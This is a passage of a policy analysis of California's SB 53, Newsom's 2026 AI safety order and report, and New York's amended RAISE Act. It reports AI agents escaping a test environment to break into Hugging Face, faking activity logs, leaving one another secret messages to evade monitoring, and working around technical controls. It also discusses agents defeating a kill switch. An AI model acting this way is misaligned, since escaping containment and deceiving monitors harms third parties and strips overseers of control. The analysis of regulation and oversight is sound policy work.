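Newsom promised to align California's law with a federal standard, not to repeal it, and only if that standard was at least as strong as California's. He did not say what the state should do about a weaker one. His condition does not bind Congress, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The offer is best read as a negotiating position. California would cooperate with a federal law that matched its own, but members of Congress who wanted to override it with a weaker one would have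 to do so without the governor's consent.

The message mentions one way that SB 53 already allows California to align with federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version instead, and it violates California law if it doesn't. The state could therefore enforce a federal guidance document that is voluntary under federal law. But the federal version need not require any report to California, so the state could lose the information the law was meant to provide.

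This route covers only incident reports. The frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower rules have no similar route, so the legislature would have to amend the law to align them.

### The first year

The state's emergency office, Cal OES, runs an online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and describes it in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office has not published how many submissions it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have reported any incidents.

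Companies' published documents are easier to check, and one of them led to the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card describing its safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

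Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that it had no definitive test for the ability and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no outcome.

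A far more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters for the test. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the framework calls for safeguards before development continues.

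The break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for requiring a report was deception of the developer, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

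That reading of the exclusion is open to question, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Later in August, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages. This looks like deception to evade monitoring, although the state would also have to show that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office has not published detailed reasoning. A spokesperson told Mission Local only that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident.

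Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, but SB 53 is not central to the case. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Among other things, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), while SB 53 allows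 up to $1 million. Bonta probably preferred the older laws because they let a court order OpenAI to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines. He has announced no penalty under SB 53 against any company.

According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. If nobody was injured, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few or none of them.

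### Existing practice or enforceable promises

The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* pointed out that many of SB 53's requirements were already standard at large AI companies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies are writing the standards that others use to judge them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

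Supporters reply that a promise means more once a company can be fined for breaking it. The law's text supports this, since SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Before 2026, the Midas Project's complaint could have brought OpenAI nothing worse than bad publicity. The law also matters more for companies that disclosed less. The Decoder gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been criticized for not releasing its safety tests.

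Under SB 53, the attorney general can more easily enforce a precise commitment than a vague one, whose meaning the company can dispute, as OpenAI did. Companies can also drop commitments. KQED cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition, rather than SB 53, could explain these changes, but the law did not prevent them.

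Enforcement also needs someone to notice a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for their commitments, but objects that it "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The audits that legislators removed would have provided some of this verification, though not until 2030.

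*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and ten others, defends SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of the original expert group and has since moved to Anthropic. The paper still concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under the current definition of an incident, the state's first annual summary could be almost empty, even though AI agents broke into another company's systems during the year.

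## California's turn towards stricter rules in 2026

In his last autumn in office, Governor Newsom sought measures he had vetoed in SB 1047 and others that legislators had cut from SB 53. In September 2026 he signed a law on independent checks of AI models and issued an executive order on AI safety. In November his administration published a report calling for state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, an emergency shutdown power and a possible cap on the use of AI to develop more AI. Neither the order nor the report imposes duties on developers, so SB 53 remains the law they have to follow.

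### The law on independent verifiers

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom issued later the same month, describes these organisations as having the technical expertise to review models objectively and recommend ways to address the risks they find. A developer could presumably ignore a recommendation it disagreed with.

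Newsom also signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors assess whether an AI system complies with state law, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The verifiers under SB 813 instead assess whether a system is safe, a harder question that state law mostly leaves open.

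Hiring a verifier appears to be voluntary for developers under SB 813, since Newsom's order asked agencies to study whether the state should require it, and in November his office listed "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" as a new proposal. Illinois had gone further in July by requiring yearly audits from 2028.

A voluntary system will probably attract the more careful developers and miss the ones that most need checking, but it still has some value as preparation. In a July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California State Assembly (2025) explained that the bill's audits would not start until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was new and needed time to grow. SB 813 might help the industry grow sooner, and if legislators later make verification compulsory, the state will already have decided who is qualified to do it.

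### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed the order on 18 September. Its first part sets deadlines for the two new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and have the auditor registry running by 1 December 2027. California is therefore unlikely to have a certified verifier before the middle of 2027. Both deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, and his successor could change or withdraw the order.

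The second part gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It had to consider whether at least four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

- requiring every large frontier developer to host verifiers inside its laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce
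- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier checking on an ongoing basis that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model

The last of these responds directly to SB 53's failure to cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The order calls for a definition that would cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

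The second change would have given private verifiers unusual power, because they would have checked companies' documents against standards they themselves judged adequate. A lenient verifier could have approved a weak framework by choosing a weak standard. The November report instead recommends that the state set the standards.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, though it revived them only as subjects for study. The order directs state agencies and places no duty on developers. Newsom's March order on state purchasing could influence companies that wanted state contracts, but this one gives the state no such influence. It also creates no rights enforceable against the state in court, so a resident could not sue if the agencies missed their deadlines.

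### The November report

The Government Operations Agency published its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

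Newsom's choice of advisers had changed since 2024, when his group included Fei-Fei Li, a public opponent of SB 1047. Hadfield has argued for years that governments should license private regulators of AI, an idea close to SB 813. Reich said on the report's release that an AI developer's staff cafeteria faces more oversight than its models, and Nelson accused large technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The new group had about two months to finish its report, compared with about nine for the 2024 group.

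The recommendations bring back most of the main ideas in SB 1047 and in some places go further:

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement | Developers must show they can do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | None required | Independent testing at every stage |
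| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release of unreasonably dangerous models | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards from the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
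| AI that develops AI | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Disclosure of computing power, and authority to impose a cap |

**Standards.** Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones. Companies would then no longer be able to avoid penalties by promising little in a vague framework.

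The governor's office says the standards should apply to "all AI companies". That scope would address Newsom's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. But a rule written for a company that trains frontier models would make little sense for one that sells a scheduling app, and some of the other recommendations apply only to developers of large systems. Legislators would have to decide which companies each standard covers, and start-ups would probably object to broad coverage, as they did in 2024.

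Independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, because a model can do damage while it is still inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check made only before public launch might have come too late.

The report also covers who pays the verifiers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued bonds also paid for the ratings.

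To reduce that pressure, the report recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). It also suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. Assignment is the stronger remedy because a verifier could give a bad report without fear of losing the client. Licensing alone would catch only serious failures. The choice between them matters more if verifiers work inside the laboratories, where they would see more but would also work every day with the people they were checking.

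Developers would pay a surcharge on their auditing fees to fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provided for. The surcharge would give a neglected project some money, but it would also make each audit more expensive, giving companies a reason to buy as little auditing as the law allowed.

**Incident reports.** Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose most safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and that a wider range of incidents would count. The wider range is probably the more important change, because the deadline applies only to incidents that fit the definition. A shorter deadline also doesn't help with undetected incidents, since SB 53's time limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Newsom's order says that some AI agents had worked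 to hack other companies for months without detection.

**Whistleblowers.** Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections shortly before the bill passed. The report recommends restoring them and also protecting former employees, who often feel freer to speak once they have found another job but whom the company can still threaten to sue.

### The emergency shutdown power

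The proposed "kill switch" would require developers of large AI systems to show that they could shut their models down in an emergency, and would allow the state to order a shutdown. Lost Coast Outpost describes the state's power as a last resort for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

SB 1047 contained only the first part. It would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The best argument for giving officials that power is that a court, though it can move quickly in an emergency, is probably slower than an AI agent that is copying itself or attacking other computers.

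According to Newsweek, the report proposes several layers of intervention rather than the single button the name suggests. A frontier model has no single place where someone can turn it off. A company may run thousands of copies at once, some in data centres that belong to cloud providers, and its agents may hold passwords to other companies' systems. Stopping the model could mean ending the agents' tasks, cancelling their passwords, cutting their internet access and finally switching off the servers. If someone has stolen the model's weights or the developer has published them, no order to the developer can stop the other copies.

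Newsom's order asked the agency to study regular testing of the switch. Such testing matters because the systems the switch has to stop may be able to interfere with it. OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in that highly capable agents can now "work around technical controls" and coordinate through unapproved channels. A switch that an agent can disable, or that relies on software the agent can edit, might work in every routine drill and fail in an emergency, so a useful test would have to let capable agents try to defeat it.

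Parag Amin, a lawyer whom Newsweek interviewed, compared the requirement to making businesses keep fire extinguishers. The comparison fits the developer's duty to have a shutdown mechanism better than the state's power to order its use, since a shutdown would cut off every customer of the model at once, possibly including hospitals and government offices. A mistaken order could do considerable harm, so a law would need to specify what evidence officials must have, how long an order lasts and how quickly a company can appeal. The state would also need officials able to judge the evidence and a detection system that could alert them in time.

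Some of the proposed authority may extend beyond emergencies. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026), reported that the plan would let officials intervene in a company's work if they decided that its models were "at risk of going rogue". That wording could cover unreleased models. If so, the plan would partly serve the same purpose as SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but officials, rather than the developer, would first judge the danger.

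### A possible cap on automated AI research

The report's newest idea concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines could build a better one, which could then do the same. The safety concern is that people may lose track of what the models are doing and that an undetected flaw in one model may pass to the next.

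The report recommends requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and giving the state the authority to limit it. *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, by AI Special Session, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The authority would apply once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe.

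AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, wants the cap to start now. It argues that AI moves faster than government, so by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. This is a serious objection to any standby power, because the state would need to notice the risk, agree that it was material and set a limit, and companies could contest each step. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report and described it as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, though a standby cap is much weaker than a ban.

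Others doubt that recursive self-improvement is a clear enough idea to regulate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published the day before the report, calls it a speculative concept and questions what the "self" refers to. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. People still decided what to build, so this was not self-improvement in the report's sense, but it is hard to say what percentage of the code Claude would have to write, or which tasks it would have to do, for it to count.

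A cap on computing power would avoid some of that difficulty because regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure autonomy. But they would still have to separate AI research from ordinary programming, and companies use the same agents for both. A developer near its limit would have an incentive to classify research as routine engineering.

The case for disclosure is much stronger. Salvaggio describes a METR study, commissioned by Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in about two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Without such evidence, the state has no good way of knowing when to impose a cap. Confidential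 reports to a state agency would protect trade secrets and still let officials judge the risk. The disclosure rule could also start immediately, whatever legislators decide about the cap.

### The special session and the next governor

All these proposals need legislation, and Newsom's term ends in early January 2027. He could call a special session, but he cannot make the legislature pass anything. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged him to call one or use the powers he already had.

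Newsom said of a special session on AI safety, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," in remarks to the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). As of 26 November, his office had not announced a decision, and legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that by 1 December Newsom was planning to issue a new executive order the following week, in support of bills that four legislators had drafted from the report. The order would let agencies begin their administrative work before the bills passed. Such an order might save some months of preparation, but only a statute can give officials the power to shut down a model.

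A special session would allow a new law to take effect much sooner. Legislators return on 7 December and can introduce bills then. In a regular session, the state constitution bars committees from acting on a new bill for 30 days unless three-quarters of the house votes to waive the wait, and Newsom will have left office by the time it ends. A law passed in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. A law passed in the 2027 regular session would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. January 2028 is three years after SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have begun.

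The decision will therefore probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former California attorney general and US health secretary. He said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that the expert panel had given him a starting point. In a statement quoted by Lost Coast Outpost, he promised early legislation to secure "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He also supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

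Neither of the two measures Becerra named commits him to a cap on automated research. On his campaign website, he promised "firm guardrails" on harms that could arise when AI speeds up dangerous capabilities or operates beyond human oversight, through a process that includes industry "but is not captured by it". This leaves him plenty of room to negotiate. Companies that have said little against the report may object more once a bill with penalties is introduced.

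AI companies' public response has been mild so far. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead Newsom's first expert group, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, had already asked California in August to strengthen the law. A company that supports independent evaluation in general might still reject a state-assigned verifier or an emergency order from Sacramento.

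### Why Newsom changed his position

The incidents of 2026 best explain California's turn towards stricter rules. Newsom's order lists attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and cases in which AI agents defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies. The request to redefine critical safety incidents is hard to explain otherwise. Ziosi and colleagues similarly observe that risks which were hypothetical before SB 53 have become "serious, documented concerns".

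This also gives Newsom a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence, and there is now more evidence. The defence is stronger for some measures than for others. A power to cap automated research would have been hard to justify in 2024. But the ability to shut down a model is a basic precaution that developers can take before they know which danger will arise, and it was already in the bill he vetoed. SB 813 and AB 1405 had also been before the legislature since 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but were not the reason they were introduced.

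Public alarm probably mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. In May 2026, Newsom invited all Californians to take part in an online consultation on AI. Holding AI companies accountable for harm was among the three themes with the strongest support, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Participants volunteered, so they may have been more worried than other residents. The results also came out nearly a month after the September order.

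Newsom is also widely expected to run for president in 2028. Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, reported that Democratic contenders were seizing on alarm about AI while Washington was deadlocked. Newsom released the November report in Washington, attacked President Trump in the announcement, and invited Congress to adopt the state's plan or treat it as a minimum. He would have had less reason to do any of this if he had wanted only to pass a state law.

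But people also regarded Newsom as a likely presidential candidate in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. Some Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, which made the veto politically safer. By 2026 the incidents had made AI safety a useful issue for a Democrat. Ambition therefore explains the publicity and timing better than the content of the proposals. Leaving office may also have made him bolder, since Becerra will have to negotiate with the companies and defend the rules in court.

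California's finances, however, give its governor a reason to avoid rules that would sharply slow AI development. The state relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and it taxes their gains on shares as income. Anthropic, many of whose shareholders live in California, was due to start trading on the stock market the day after the report came out, and Salvaggio gives its target valuation as $1.4 trillion. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. The revenue at stake may be part of why the report recommends the authority to impose a cap but doesn't recommend a cap itself. No public record shows that tax revenue influenced that choice, and the experts may have thought an immediate cap premature.

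## New York: how Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it on 19 December only after legislators agreed to replace its entire text with a version based on SB 53. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

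### How chapter amendments work

Each bill that becomes law in New York forms a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes the first. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany explains the practice in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). For a disputed bill, it usually goes like this:

1. The legislature passes the bill, and its leaders hold it until the governor's office asks for it.
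2. The governor's staff review the bill and send back a "redline", a copy marked with the changes the governor wants.
3. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private.
4. The governor signs the original bill, with an approval memo that outlines the agreed changes but sometimes omits the specifics.
5. The legislature passes the amendment in its next session, usually between January and March, and the governor signs that too.

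The original bill is the law until the governor signs the amendment. The agreement is not legally binding, so legislators could in theory refuse to pass the amendment after the governor signs the original bill. Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which legislators had done so. They have good reason to keep their word, because the same governor will probably decide on their bills the following year.

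Chapter amendments range from correcting a wrong reference to undoing much of what the legislature voted for. In a hypothetical example from Reinvent Albany, a bill cuts the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000, and the amendment sets it at $12,000. The governor gets credit for signing a reform even though the amendment reverses more than half of the cut. Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate, according to a 2024 analysis cited by the Rockland County Business Journal.

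Control of the calendar gives the governor much of her power in these talks. She has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after the legislature delivers it, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* explains. But legislative leaders usually wait for her to request it, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). This convention lets her leave a difficult bill until December, although they could force a decision by delivering it sooner.

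By then the regular session is long over. If she vetoes the bill, its sponsors must either win two-thirds of each house to override her or pass it again the next year. They may prefer a weaker law to none. But legislators sometimes hold out when they suspect the governor is bluffing about a popular bill. "It's a game of chicken until the very end," Senator Brad Hoylman told City & State (2021), a magazine about New York politics.

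Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, but Hochul did not receive it until 9 December, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). The delay gave her an alternative that was unavailable in June, because Senator Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill only in July.

### The bill that legislators passed

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), was closer in several ways to SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, than to SB 53. It covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models, so a company with no revenue could fall under it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

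The bill also counted some smaller models as frontier models if developers had made them by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Supporters wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, but the clause might have missed them. It applied only to distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, and the developer still had to have spent over $100 million in total on the final training runs of its frontier models.

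Before deploying a model, a developer had to adopt a written safety protocol with reasonable protections against "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to publish a redacted protocol, show officials a fuller one on request and record their tests in enough detail for them to be repeated, which were similar to the duties in SB 1047.

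The bill also banned developers from releasing a model, or using it internally for most purposes, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Stolen model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request could qualify, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

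Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says Hochul's amendments also removed yearly outside audits and special protections for whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an audit among the law's duties. The bill that both houses passed contained neither measure, so Hochul cannot have removed them. Both law firms were probably working from an earlier draft.

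### Lobbying and the December redline

The American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025, Transformer found. It also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads offered readers a form letter to send to the governor. Two other industry groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill.

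Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his bill on children and social media two years earlier. Bores had sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and said some had engaged seriously. He complained that the groups spending the most against it, particularly Californian venture capital firms, had declined to suggest changes at that stage. Supporters included labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton. In one poll, 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill.

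Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who was seeking re-election in 2026. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the industry association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. Bores held one that raised $250,000, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act ...*. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations did not affect government decisions.

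On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a redline that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text copied almost word for word from SB 53. One person told Lapowsky that the message to legislators was "Take it or leave it." Hochul's office did not publish the document, so the press accounts rely on unnamed people who had read it. But the accounts agree on the main points, and the text that became law supports them.

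The redline went further than some in the industry had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. One source saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill, because the large developers already had to follow the same rules in California. Hochul's version would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations as well.

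### The bargain at signing

Hochul signed the original bill one day before her deadline and eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Negotiations had at first appeared stuck, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators could not get her to drop California's text as the base, but they persuaded her to strengthen parts of it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

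| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Agreed in December 2025, signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly harm that has already occurred | The same four kinds as in SB 53 |
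| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Supervision | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Press accounts mention no new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general suing over violations |

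Hochul objected in her approval message that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The objection has some merit, because a court would have had to decide what counted as an "appropriate" safeguard or an "unreasonable" risk. But she could have asked legislators to define those terms. Instead, the amendments removed the duties that depended on them. The final text specifies in more detail which subjects a developer must write about, but it requires the developer to do less.

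The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps most of SB 53 but changes some important words. While California asks large developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. The added detail could matter in court because either state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI defended itself against the first alleged violation of SB 53 by calling its own framework ambiguous, and a New York developer would have less room to write an ambiguous one.

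Legislators promoted the 72-hour reporting deadline more than any other change. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay its report until a long investigation has removed all doubt. But the amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident, which limits the deadline's effect. As in California, most of the qualifying events involve death, injury or enormous damage.

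The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the definition matters. The original reporting rules would have been in force since 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed the bill. Because the agents attacked another company without a user's request, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to New York within 72 hours of learning of it, although it might have disputed whether the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law was not yet in force, and it uses California's definition, under which officials there decided that OpenAI had no duty to report.

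The original act remained law until Hochul signed the amendments, so its ban on dangerous releases was technically in force for about eight days in March. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

Legislators also gave up the attorney general's power to seek an injunction under the act, though New York's general law against repeated illegality in business might still allow one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the act has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53. Employees therefore have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

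The sponsors nevertheless treated the result as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores, who was running for Congress, said they had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their joint statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), emphasized the reporting deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the new office. Berman and Oberfield, lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King, thought the law "does not advance substantively further" than California's. That is fair for the duties on developers, apart from the deadline and the framework wording, but they undervalue the new office.

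### The new office and registration

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Cooley points out that the department already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises. DIGIT will receive incident reports and developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, whereas California lets the developer choose another schedule.

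DIGIT can also write binding rules, which California's emergency office cannot. These rules can add reporting or publication duties for developers, such as providing information after an incident or sending their frameworks to DIGIT. DIGIT could therefore recover some of the information the original bill would have given the state, without another vote in the legislature. It probably could not restore the ban on dangerous releases, because the law lets it regulate reporting and transparency but not block a model.

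New York also closes a gap in SB 53. Both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but New York requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of anything they send to federal authorities. DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. States with no frontier AI law could then learn about risks inside the labs, and New York would be testing a form of interstate supervision.

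Large frontier developers must register by filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT, and renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company, its New York offices and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did within the past five years. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out for themselves which companies its law covers.

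The law sets no safety test for registration, so registering is not the same as obtaining a licence. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The fine would do little to deter a company determined not to register, although bad publicity might deter it.

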